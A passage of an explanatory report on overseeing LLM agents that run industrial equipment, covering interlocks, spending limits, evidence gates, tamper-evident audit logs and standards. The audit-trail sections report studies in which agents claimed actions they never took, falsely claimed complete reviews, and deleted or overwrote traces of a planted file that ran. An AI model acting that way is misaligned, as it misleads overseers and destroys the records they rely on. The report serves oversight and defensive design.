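Ordinary software can also check whether an agent's proposals conflict with each other. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents propose combinations of ten defences for an IoT gateway, such as blocking a device or dividing the network. A separate program rejected combinations that conflicted or would overload the gateway, and it could fall back to a safe default. No conflicting combination took effect in runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions. As with the motor checks, this result depends on having a complete list of conflicts.

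An interlock is a fixed mechanism that blocks or stops equipment when a dangerous condition is present. For example, a PLC might prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, controller and valves or switches, and is used only to bring the process to a safe state. For the pump, a separate vibration sensor and relay could cut the motor's power when vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second, whatever the agent or the PLC commands. This sensor must not depend on the gateway that supplies the agent's readings.

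On Penkov and colleagues' coating machine, the same software applies the interlocks to the agent and to the operators' panels, so staff maintain only one set of rules. But the agent's tools report success as soon as the machine accepts a request, which may be before an interlock refuses it, so the agent has to read the machine's state after every command. An abort took about 30 seconds to shut the machine down, and an open dialog box could stall the shutdown. A plant should measure how long its own stop takes before relying on it.

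### When holding still is unsafe

A refused command leaves the pump as it was, which is often the safe outcome. But suppose the agent has slowed the pump and a second production line starts, adding 420 kilowatts of heat that the reduced flow can't carry away. If the loop holds 10 tonnes of water, the water warms by

420 ÷ (10,000 × 4.18) ≈ 0.01°C per second

or about 0.6°C per minute. It would go from 20°C to 24°C in less than seven minutes, so an agent that has to wait ten minutes between steps would act too late.

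For this reason, the limits in the worked example apply only to speed reductions. The agent can return the pump to 1,500 rpm without waiting, but earlier cuts still count towards the hourly limit, so it can't get around the limit by repeatedly raising and lowering the speed. The plant also shouldn't depend on the agent to detect the heat, so the PLC can restore full speed by itself at 22°C and start the spare pump at 23°C.

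Stopping needs similar care. If high vibration trips CW-2, the PLC should start CW-3. If the flow hasn't recovered within, say, 30 seconds, the PLC should also shut down the machines.

The agent can also fail. CISA asks owners to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. It also warns that adding AI creates new failure states, which owners should include in their safety and incident procedures. The pump's agent could send the PLC a signal every minute. After five missed signals, the PLC would ignore the agent and return to 1,500 rpm, because holding the last speed could leave the pump too slow on a hot afternoon. Running the plant without the agent for a day every few months would show whether the fallback still works and whether staff still know how to monitor the vibration.

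### Limits on buying

The same kinds of limit apply to the ERP system. If the agent may place orders of up to €500 without approval, a misled agent could spend €14,700 in a month by placing a €490 order every day. The plant therefore also needs a monthly cap, such as €1,500, and perhaps a limit on quantity, such as two bearings per pump per year.

An approved supplier list restricts where the money can go. The agent should be able to choose from the list but not add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details, because either permission would let it get around that restriction. Software can also compare each price with the last one paid for the same part.

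Separation of duties means no single person or agent can complete a risky transaction. For example, the agent requests a bearing, a planner approves the request, the storeroom confirms the delivery, and the accounts department pays only if the order, delivery and invoice match. In the Australian Signals Directorate's fictional procurement case, separate roles would have let the attacker make false requests but not make the payments.

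The Australian guidance also suggests using separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting. As with approval by a second agent, this gives little protection if the agents use the same model and documents, so it is safer to have a person or a fixed rule approve payments.

A spending cap doesn't limit actions that cost nothing, such as reserving parts and opening work orders. These need their own limits, like a rule that at least one bearing must stay unreserved.

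### When permitted actions add up to a harmful one

A cap can catch the same action repeated many times, but a combination of different actions is harder to catch. Suppose the agent slows CW-2, opens a work order that takes CW-3 out of service, and reserves the last bearing for a third pump. Each action may be within its limit, but together they leave the factory with one weakened pump, no standby and no spare bearing.

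*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example in which an agent reads a user's calendar, moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, and emails colleagues the reason. The agent has permission to read the calendar, edit it and send emails, but combining these actions reveals private medical information.

To prevent this, the software that checks each action has to take account of earlier ones. Doshi and colleagues sort such rules into four groups, which also suit the pump:

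- **Always refuse:** taking CW-3 out of service while CW-2 is slowed.
- **Always require:** reading the flow meter after every speed change.
- **Allow without asking:** opening an inspection order for a pump that is running.
- **Ask a person:** reserving the last spare part.

They tested their approach on a mathematical model of the calendar agent. A program checked every sequence of actions up to a set length. It found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings while following the rules. This is stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but it applies only to the model, and they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

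### Getting data out of the plant and commands in

A plant can send readings to an agent without letting any outside computer open a connection into the plant. In a push-based design, a server inside the plant sends readings to a copy of the database outside, and the agent reads the copy. CISA prefers this design, or a broker that sends out only the data or summaries the AI needs. For data going to business networks, it recommends one-way transfer through staging areas that keep records for auditors.

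A data diode enforces the one-way rule in hardware. It has an optical transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back. This is less convenient, because the agent can't request more detailed readings and the sender can't confirm that its data arrived.

Two of the agent's four actions are unaffected because the maintenance and ERP systems are already on the business side. But a command to slow or stop the pump has to enter the plant network, so the plant can no longer guarantee that nothing gets in, only that the checking software has accepted whatever does.

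The plant can limit what passes from the agent's network into its own. The agent leaves its request in a buffer zone between the two networks, where a program inside the plant collects it. The program accepts only a pump from a fixed list and a speed within the permitted range. Free text, files and login sessions can't cross. An attacker who controls the agent could still change the pump's speed within its limits, but couldn't use this route to reprogram the PLC unless that program had a flaw.

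Many plants might do better to leave the diode in place and have an operator type in the agent's recommended speed. The delay does little harm when the problem is a worn bearing.

Separation also doesn't help much against an attacker who is already inside the network. ExecutiveGov reports that in October 2026 the NSA urged owners of operational technology in national security and defence to assume that attackers may already be in their networks, and to keep verifying every user, device and communication.

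### Evidence before an irreversible action

A correct diagnosis doesn't by itself justify an action. An agent may be right that a pump's bearing is failing and still be wrong to stop the pump. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from LLMs, therefore evaluates the proposed action as well as the answer. A proposal that fails one safety gate can't compensate by doing well on another, and only proposals that pass every gate are compared on usefulness.

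Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a way to base such gates on evidence. The agent can plan however it likes, but it can't carry out certain high-risk actions itself. For stopping CW-2, the method would work like this:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central program, the hub, gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects signed statements from independent sources. The flow meter's system might confirm that CW-3 carries the full flow, the maintenance system that nobody is working on CW-3, and the production system that no sensitive batch is running. Each signature covers the request's identifier and an expiry time.
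3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule allows the action, the hub stops the pump or issues a narrow permission to do so, and it records the decision.

The agent can deliver the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. An approval token proves that a person agreed, but it doesn't prove that the spare pump is running. A plant could require both the token and the signed evidence.

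Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept, with software releases and medical prescriptions as examples, but no results from regular use. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges most of the following limits. A signed statement, like a signed sensor reading, can still be false. CW-3 could fail just after its flow meter reports, so the expiry time has to be short. An agent can also split a harmful goal into several steps that each have valid evidence.

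Requiring three statements also adds limited protection, because each confirms a different fact and none checks the others. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently, at least one will be wrong in about 3% of requests. Two sources should confirm that CW-3 is really delivering water, since that is the most important fact. This much checking is reasonable for stopping the only cooling pump but excessive for opening a work order.

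### What fixed limits cost

Limits sometimes block useful actions. In the dry-room trial, the software blocked changes to the chilled water that were recommended in the plant's own operating knowledge. How often this happens varies greatly with the design. One of the text filters that Taukoor and colleagues tested flagged 26 of 49 requests labelled harmless, partly because it had no information about the plant's rules or the machine's state. Penkov and colleagues cite a trapped-ion laboratory where a safety filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts, although attack tests showed that one of the filter's stages could still be evaded.

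Limits also need upkeep. A plant with 200 pumps and six limits per pump has 1,200 limits to maintain. At ten minutes each, an annual review takes 200 hours. A limit can go out of date between reviews. If someone fits a larger impeller, the same speed delivers a different flow, and the range tested with the old impeller has not been tested with the new one. Checking the affected limits as part of the plant's change procedure would catch this sooner than an annual review.

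Harm from hazards that nobody foresaw is the hardest to estimate. The coating machine's checks protect the equipment but don't model the coating process. In the first scored deposition, the spacing of the mirror's layers was 20% off target, even though the recipe was valid. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the error was 0.79%. A pump can likewise stay within every speed limit and still shake a nearby pipe loose if a permitted speed matches the pipe's natural frequency.

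### Finding the hazards that the limits miss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before they cause harm. Engineers use it in aviation and other fields, and the Australian guidance recommends it for AI agents, along with a security version called STPA-Sec. Engineers using STPA start from the losses people want to avoid and study how the parts control each other, whereas many other methods start from the parts that might break. STPA can therefore find accidents in which every part works as designed.

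For the pump, the analysis begins with losses, such as an injured technician or a spoiled batch. Next come the hazards that could lead to them, such as cooling water above 24°C while the machines are running. The team then draws who commands what and what information comes back: the operator, the agent, the PLC, the pump and the sensors. For each command, it considers four ways in which the command could be unsafe:

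| How "slow CW-2" could be unsafe | Example | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command when the pump needs it | The agent misses a failing bearing | A separate vibration trip |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | CW-3 is dismantled and the day is hot | Software checks CW-3 and the water temperature first |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | CW-2 slows before CW-3 has reached full speed | Software waits for flow from CW-3 |
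| It lasts too long or ends too soon | CW-2 stays slow after the repair | The slowdown expires and the PLC restores 1,500 rpm |

The last row shows a gap in the worked example, which limited how fast and how far the agent could slow the pump but not how long the pump could stay slow.

Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to office agents by listing everyone the agent affects and what each values. For the pump, the list would include the night-shift technician, who never uses the agent but has to carry out its work orders.

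STPA takes a lot of skilled work, so engineers may want an LLM to help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such LLM tools and finds hazards in them, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report that is issued with unresolved errors. Even a careful human team can't prove that it has found every hazard, and it has to repeat the analysis whenever the plant changes, for instance when someone gives the agent a fifth action.

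## What must an audit trail record, and when can it be trusted?

Suppose the pump's agent stops CW-2 at 08:21 on a Tuesday while the spare, CW-3, is in pieces. A control-room operator and a shift manager both approved the stop. The factory loses its cooling and a batch spoils, but when a technician opens the pump, the bearing is sound. An audit trail should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened, so the best way to design one is to start from the questions an investigator would ask:

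| Question | What the record must contain |
|---|---|
| Was the vibration really high? | Each reading the agent used, with its sensor, unit, time and quality flag |
| What else did the agent receive? | The notes, manuals and tool results in its prompt |
| Which software made the decision? | Versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the plant's rules |
| What did the agent ask for? | Every tool call with its exact arguments and result, including refused calls |
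| Who allowed it, and on what information? | The approvers, the times and the text on their screens |
| What reached the pump? | The command sent and the PLC's response |
| What did the pump do? | Speed, flow and power measured afterwards |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for agents in general. It records an action's effects as things like return values and changes to stored data. That is not enough for a pump, because a tool can return "success" as soon as the PLC accepts a command, whether or not the motor responds. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposed framework without test results, would also log each version of the rules, so that an investigator could judge a decision by the rules that applied when it was made.

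### One stop, written out

A record of the stop might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request number | 18,204 |
| Agent | maintenance-agent-02, certificate 7F3A |
| Trigger | CW-2 vibration above 5 for ten minutes, 08:14:00 |
| Versions | Model build 2026-11-03, instructions 14, tools 9, pump rules 31 |
| Reading used | 9.6 mm/s, sensor VT-21, measured 08:14:00, received 08:14:02, quality "good" |
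| Material retrieved | 30 days of CW-2 vibration (fingerprint a41c…), bearing manual section 6 (fingerprint 09be…) |
| Tool call | `stop_pump(pump="CW-2")`, 08:14:31 |
| Rule check | CW-3 flow 0 kg/s, so two approvals required |
| Text shown to approvers | "Stop CW-2. Vibration 9.6, alarm limit 5. No spare until Thursday. Cooling will be lost." |
| Approvals | Operator 117 at 08:19:40, shift manager 42 at 08:20:55 |
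| Command sent | Stop CW-2 at 08:21:07, PLC response "accepted" |
| Measured effect | Flow from 20 to 0 kg/s by 08:21:12, machines shut down by PLC at 08:21:42 |
| Hash of previous entry | c07d… |

The executor, the program that checks and carries out the agent's requests, would write this as several entries with the same request number, because the effect is still unknown when it records the approval and it should never edit an old entry.

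With this record, the investigator can work out much of what happened without interviewing anyone. The maintenance system shows that a technician replaced sensor VT-21 on Monday. The agent never retrieved that work order, and the approvers' screen didn't show it. The pump's separate vibration trip has its own sensor, which read 2.2 all morning. The likely causes are therefore a bad sensor and an approval screen that left out the replacement, a fact that might have made the operator hesitate.

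### One missing field can make a rule uncheckable

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can hold an agent system accountable without adequate records. An auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

They also prove that if checking a rule requires a particular field, and that field is missing from every relevant entry, an auditor can't determine whether the agent complied, however many other entries there are. For example, the plant requires two approvals for stopping CW-2 unless CW-3 carries the full flow. If the log omits CW-3's flow, an auditor can't tell whether one approval was enough. A plant should therefore write its rules first and derive the fields from them.

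The log should also record refused requests, for the same reason. Suppose the agent asks for a speed of zero, is refused, and then asks for a stop. The stop looks like a way around the refusal, but it would look routine if the log left out the first request.

Nian and colleagues give indirect evidence that agents lack good records. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers take these problems as a sign that the projects would also fail the harder test of producing trustworthy records.

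Their evidence that good records add little delay is stronger. They tested software that checks every tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. The software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a language model takes to respond. It also blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Recovering information after the logs are lost is much harder. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants statistical patterns in each agent's wording so an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but identified agents only 22% to 24% of the time in a harsher test that removed all their identifiers. It can't recover a stop command, because the command leaves no such wording behind. All three sets of results come from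 the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

### Why the agent's own account is not evidence

An agent's summary of its work is generated text, like its other written output, and is not guaranteed to match what the agent did. In the dry room, Joo and Kim's agents reported setpoint changes they had never made.

Summaries also leave out most of what an agent does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with their tool-call logs, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, so some omission was inevitable. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

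When the agent had departed from its original plan, the reports also tended to drift towards that plan. For the pump, the report would describe the planned inspection and slowdown, even though the agent skipped the inspection. The measure is coarse because the reports contain so few claims, and the result may not carry over from coding to maintenance.

False claims of completeness are common too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that fitted within their working memory. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened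 every file. If an agent writes "checked all vibration data since March" in a work order, its statement is therefore weak evidence that it did so. A log of its database queries would show whether it had.

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests with a planted file that could run in place of a genuine software module. One agent reported that the planted file had never run, but an independent log recorded 19 executions. In other trials, agents deleted or overwrote the traces, but the file system's own log still had the evidence.

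### Matching records from separate systems

The executor's log is better evidence than the agent's summary, but it can also be wrong or incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder protects the entries it receives and can't guarantee that every action reaches it. A plant can find missing entries by comparing the executor's log with records that other systems made independently:

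| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The PLC logged a stop that the executor never sent | Someone or something reached the PLC by another route |
| The executor sent a command that the PLC never logged | The command got lost or went to another controller |
| The PLC logged a stop, but the electricity meter shows full power | The stop failed, or a label is wrong |
| The gateway's reading differs from the one in the agent's prompt | Software changed the value on the way |
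| The ERP system holds an order that the executor never placed | Another login placed it |

The comparison is useful only if the records are separate. If the PLC's log passes through the executor's computer before it is stored, an intruder on that computer can make the two logs agree. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

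Clock differences can make untampered records contradict each other. If the PLC's clock is 15 seconds slow, it logs the 08:21:07 stop at 08:20:52. The shift manager approved at 08:20:55, so the pump seems to have stopped before anyone had full authority to stop it. If one clock may be wrong by up to *a* seconds and the other by up to *b*, timestamps prove the order of two events only when they are more than *a + b* seconds apart. The 12 seconds between the second approval and the stop are enough if both clocks are accurate to within half a second, but not if they are accurate only to within ten seconds.

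The plant should synchronise its clocks, log any remaining difference between them every day, and use a time standard without daylight saving. Storing both the time a measurement was taken and the time it arrived also makes stale readings easier to spot.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also number each event and mark events that happened concurrently. The numbers give the order in which one recorder wrote its entries, but not where those entries fall relative to the ones in the PLC's log. To link the two logs, the PLC should store the executor's request number if it can. A stop logged with request number 18,204 must have come after that request, even if the timestamps put it earlier.

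### A separate identity for each agent

The Australian guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate, because a shared login hides who did what. It also recommends a registry of approved agents, which the owner regularly compares with the agents running. Any agent or key missing from the registry gets no access.

An audit trail should show why an agent acted as well as which agent it was. Suppose the diagnosis agent asks the purchasing agent for a bearing. The ERP system records the purchasing agent, but if the order was wrong, the mistake may lie in the diagnosis. Each record should therefore identify who made the request, state what authority came with the request and link to the earlier record. Nian and colleagues found that their own software captured the immediate actor but only part of this chain. The full chain would also help to trace confused-deputy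 attacks.

### What a chained hash detects

A hash function H turns any data into a short code. Changing a single digit of the data gives a completely different code, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. To chain a log, software calculates a hash for each new record rᵢ from that record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone changes an approver's name in record 500, the record no longer matches its hash, h₅₀₀. If they also replace h₅₀₀, the new value does not match h₅₀₁, which was calculated from the old one. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash.

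An intruder with full control of the log can do that, because the calculation isn't secret. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents in genetic engineering, points out that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log that lost its last ten entries therefore looks like one that never had them. The remedy is to keep copies of the latest hash and the entry count somewhere the intruder can't reach.

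| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with the latest hash kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry and leaves the rest | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone deletes the last ten entries | Misses it | Detects it |
| Someone edits an entry and recalculates all later hashes | Misses it | Detects it |
| The sensor reported 9.6 when the true value was 2.2 | Misses it | Misses it |
| A command bypassed the recorder | Misses it | Misses it |

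The second and third rows apply only to entries older than the last saved hash. The fourth row covers what happened to CW-2, where even a perfect chain would preserve a false reading.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last entry, because no entry followed it. Adding a combined hash for each batch of 100 entries caught all ten. Neither method could detect a complete replacement of the log, because the new log was internally consistent. Detecting that required a hash stored outside the log, in this case on a public blockchain.

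The full system took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per entry, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Saving the hashes on a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries. A plant that needs records only for its own investigations doesn't need a blockchain, and Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for that purpose. A blockchain makes more sense when, for example, a plant and its AI supplier are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record keeper.

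How often to save the hash depends on how much history the plant can risk losing. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots run by language models, suggests saving it after every privileged action in high-risk uses. For the pump, the executor could send the latest hash to another department's server after each speed change or stop, and otherwise once an hour. An intruder could then erase at most an hour of routine entries undetected.

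### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The Australian guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that logs be deleted only with a person's approval. An agent with write access could erase records of its mistakes by accident, on an attacker's instructions or while tidying up. It could also add an approval that nobody gave, and that entry would pass the chain's checks like any other.

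Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design that keeps the log where the agent cannot write to it. The agent proposes an action, a gate made of ordinary software allows or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Each approval works once and only for the exact file it covers.

The test used 313 cases on a Windows computer. Of 117 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 98.3% succeeded when the agent ran commands directly, 30.8% with the four roles in place, and 7.7% when the operating system also restricted what the agent's commands could change. With those restrictions added, the system refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. The restrictions therefore provided much of the protection, and the ledger itself blocked nothing. Jing calculated the 7.7% with a model of the restrictions. Of 66 commands run under the real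 restrictions, 7.6% succeeded, though the commands that got through differed from those in the model.

Placing a file outside the agent's folder didn't always protect it. One command deleted a test file on another drive without warning. In a trial run with the restrictions switched off, two commands reached the live system through a network share and deleted a protected file. A plant should therefore keep its log on a separate computer that accepts new entries from the executor and has no command for changing old ones.

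The ledger also lost records without any attack. When two programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight programs 31.32% did. A plant could easily have this problem during an emergency, when several agents and operators act at the same time and the log matters most. Making each program wait its turn cut the loss to zero in all repeat tests, although each write took about 4.5 times as long.

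A chained hash might not reveal such losses, because software can build a valid chain from whichever entries survive. If the executor numbers each entry before trying to write it, a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when it read the ledger, so the plant needs to count the damaged lines too.

### Volume and confidential data

Logging everything would produce a lot of data. A plant with 200 pumps, each read every 15 seconds, collects 1.15 million readings a day. At 512 bytes each, they would take up about 215 gigabytes a year, not counting prompts and manuals. The Australian guidance warns that agent logs can become so large and repetitive that useful information is hard to extract.

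An audit trail needs a full copy of the readings behind each action, but not of every reading the plant collects. The plant's database may later replace old readings with daily averages, which would erase a spike that led the agent to stop a pump. The plant can store a manual once and put its hash in the record of each action that relied on it. If an agent takes 500 actions a year and each needs 100 kilobytes of supporting material, the total is only 50 megabytes. Bilal and colleagues tie audit requirements to an agent's level of autonomy, which would mean lighter records for an agent that can only read data.

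Detailed records can also expose staff names, production recipes and suppliers' prices. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's contents with a separate key and chain only a fingerprint and some basic details, so an outside auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand gets only three keys. The protection is weaker if a court demands the key to a whole batch, since that key can be used to derive the key for every entry in the batch.

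Destroying the encryption keys makes the contents unreadable without breaking the chain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies privacy law. Legal retention periods may require the plant to keep the keys for as long as the records. Nian and colleagues leave open how to reconcile detailed records with collecting as little personal data as possible.

### Should the log include the agent's reasoning?

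Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators will want to read it. The Australian guidance recommends monitoring this reasoning, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of the audit trail because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and suppliers' contracts may forbid storing it.

More fundamentally, the stated reasoning may not be what caused the action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite research in which models' explanations differed from the process that produced their answers. An agent might write that it stopped CW-2 because of the vibration when a phrase in the manual was the deciding factor. The reasoning is still worth keeping where the contract allows it, since it can suggest where to look, but the log should label it as the agent's statement.

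Replaying the decision is a better way to test a suspected cause. The investigator gives the same model version the recorded prompt, first with the original reading of 9.6 and then with 2.2, and blocks its tools from reaching the plant. If the agent asks for a stop only with the high reading, the reading probably mattered. Each version of the prompt needs many runs because the model's answers can vary. When Jing asked three models to judge the same cases five times at their lowest randomness setting, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Replay becomes impossible if the supplier withdraws or changes the model, so it is best to replay a serious incident soon.

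### Logs that nobody reads

People are unlikely to read these records line by line. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who mostly supervised agents with spot checks and rules of thumb. They also cite user studies in which people found raw action logs cumbersome, and a display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Software can do much of the reading if the log has structured fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for the relevant safety check. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They wrote both the failures and the searches, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller in a real investigation.

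For the pump, a nightly program could check that each PLC command has a matching request, each request has the approvals it needed, no entry numbers are missing, and the chain still matches the saved hash. Staff would then see only the exceptions. Each month, the plant could also ask someone who wasn't on shift to reconstruct one real action from the records alone. If that person can't establish what the approver saw or whether the pump slowed, the plant can add the missing field before the records are needed to investigate an accident.

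## What do official guidance, standards and law require?

Most of the legal rules that apply to the pump's agent were written for machines, networks, software products or AI in general. Government agencies have published advice specifically for agents, but it is voluntary. The binding duties depend on where the plant is, what it supplies and what the agent can change. In the EU, some of the most relevant duties start only in 2027 or 2028.

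### What the agencies advise

Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK produced the principles that CISA published on 3 December 2025. The principles are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and cover machine-learning models, LLMs and agents. Following them is voluntary.

The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and they use "safety" only for physical safety. This covers deciding whether a technician can safely approach a shaking pump, but not choosing a bearing supplier. For control in general, the agencies ask owners to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, which allows some automatic action. They also ask owners to check first whether an established technology would do the job. For example, a vibration alarm with a fixed threshold might do much of the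 pump agent's work.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies is stricter, but it mainly concerns agents in IT environments. For governance in OT, it refers readers to the December principles. The FBI and the German and Dutch agencies did not take part in the May guidance, which is addressed to government, critical infrastructure and industry, including companies that develop or sell agents. Its general rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to critical systems.

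The rule of keeping agents to low-risk tasks doesn't match current practice, as the agencies recognise. Their introduction describes agents that increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". In the SANS survey, about a quarter of AI deployments in operation could write to control systems. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept agents to low-risk tasks. They probably mean low-risk tasks to be the default, and the controls to be for organisations that go further anyway.

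The agencies set no threshold for "low-risk". Opening a work order would normally qualify, stopping the only cooling pump would not, and a small speed change within a tested range could be argued either way. The dry-room trial changed working equipment, but its limits were so narrow that Joo and Kim could have reasonably argued that each change was low-risk.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which CISA and its partners recommend, is also voluntary. It dates from January 2023, before companies commonly gave language models access to tools. NIST has since taken two steps on agents, neither of which imposed requirements on plants. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents.

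### Why functional-safety standards fit language models badly

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for electronic and programmable systems that protect people and their surroundings from dangerous equipment. The pump's separate vibration trip could be one. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a protective function that a plant needs no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that the function fails when needed:

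| Level | Probability of failure must be below | Failure-free tests needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, gives the number of independent tests without a failure that would support the limit with 95% confidence. Engineers don't normally rely on such tests alone. They also calculate hardware failure rates and follow a strict process for software. They write down each safety requirement, trace it through the design and code, and have independent people assess the result.

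That process suits a relay or a short program. With an LLM, no engineer wrote the rules that turn a vibration reading into a decision, so there is nothing to trace back to a requirement. Most of the evidence would have to come from testing. The three hundred tests would have to represent the faults the pump will actually have, and they would have to be repeated for each new version of the model. The standard's 2010 edition lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

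A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, offers guidance on AI and functional safety but sets no requirements. It classifies AI partly by whether it makes the safety decision itself, influences the safety function indirectly, or has no influence because engineers have separated the two. ISO and IEC have also been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

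For the pump, the practical answer is to certify the trip and keep the agent away from it. But separation alone isn't enough, because the agent can change how often the plant needs the trip. The expected rate of dangerous events is roughly

demands per year × probability that the trip fails

Suppose the trip fails 5% of the time, which is within SIL 1. With one demand a year, a dangerous event gets through about once in 20 years. If a badly behaved agent pushes the pump into dangerous vibration every month, the rate rises to 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 a year, or one event every 20 months, even though the trip is just as reliable.

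IEC 61508 partly covers this. An owner can't claim that an ordinary control system not built to the standard fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The same limit should apply to an agent that acts as part of ordinary control. Without evidence, even that rate would be a generous assumption, and 14 dry-room runs are not nearly enough to support it.

### Industrial security standards

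IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, fits agents better. The plant owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls the connections between them, called conduits. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). The requirements include identifying users and software, restricting what each may do, and recording events. A plant can treat the agent as one more software user, give it its own zone, and let only speed requests for CW-2 through the conduit.

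The series helps less when the agent has the right identity and permission but makes the wrong decision, for example because of a false maintenance note.

Newer standards address AI, but mostly in offices and data centres. In December 2025, CISA and its partners noted that international AI standards were broadly aligned with IT, but still pointed owners to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, including baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. By May 2026, ETSI had raised those requirements from a technical specification to a European Standard, and the Australian guidance linked to the new version.

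All of these standards are voluntary, but they become binding when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. A plant's obligations may therefore come from its customers' contracts as much as from legislation.

### EU law and its dates

Several EU laws could apply to the pump and its agent. This is their status on 5 December 2026:

| Law | Who has most of the duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
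| NIS2 Directive | Companies in listed sectors | Through national laws, due by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery | From 20 January 2027, with extra AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Suppliers and users of any AI | Since 2 February 2025, in milder form since 27 July 2026 |
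| AI Act, high-risk uses such as water supply | Suppliers and users of that AI | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly suppliers | From 2 August 2028 |

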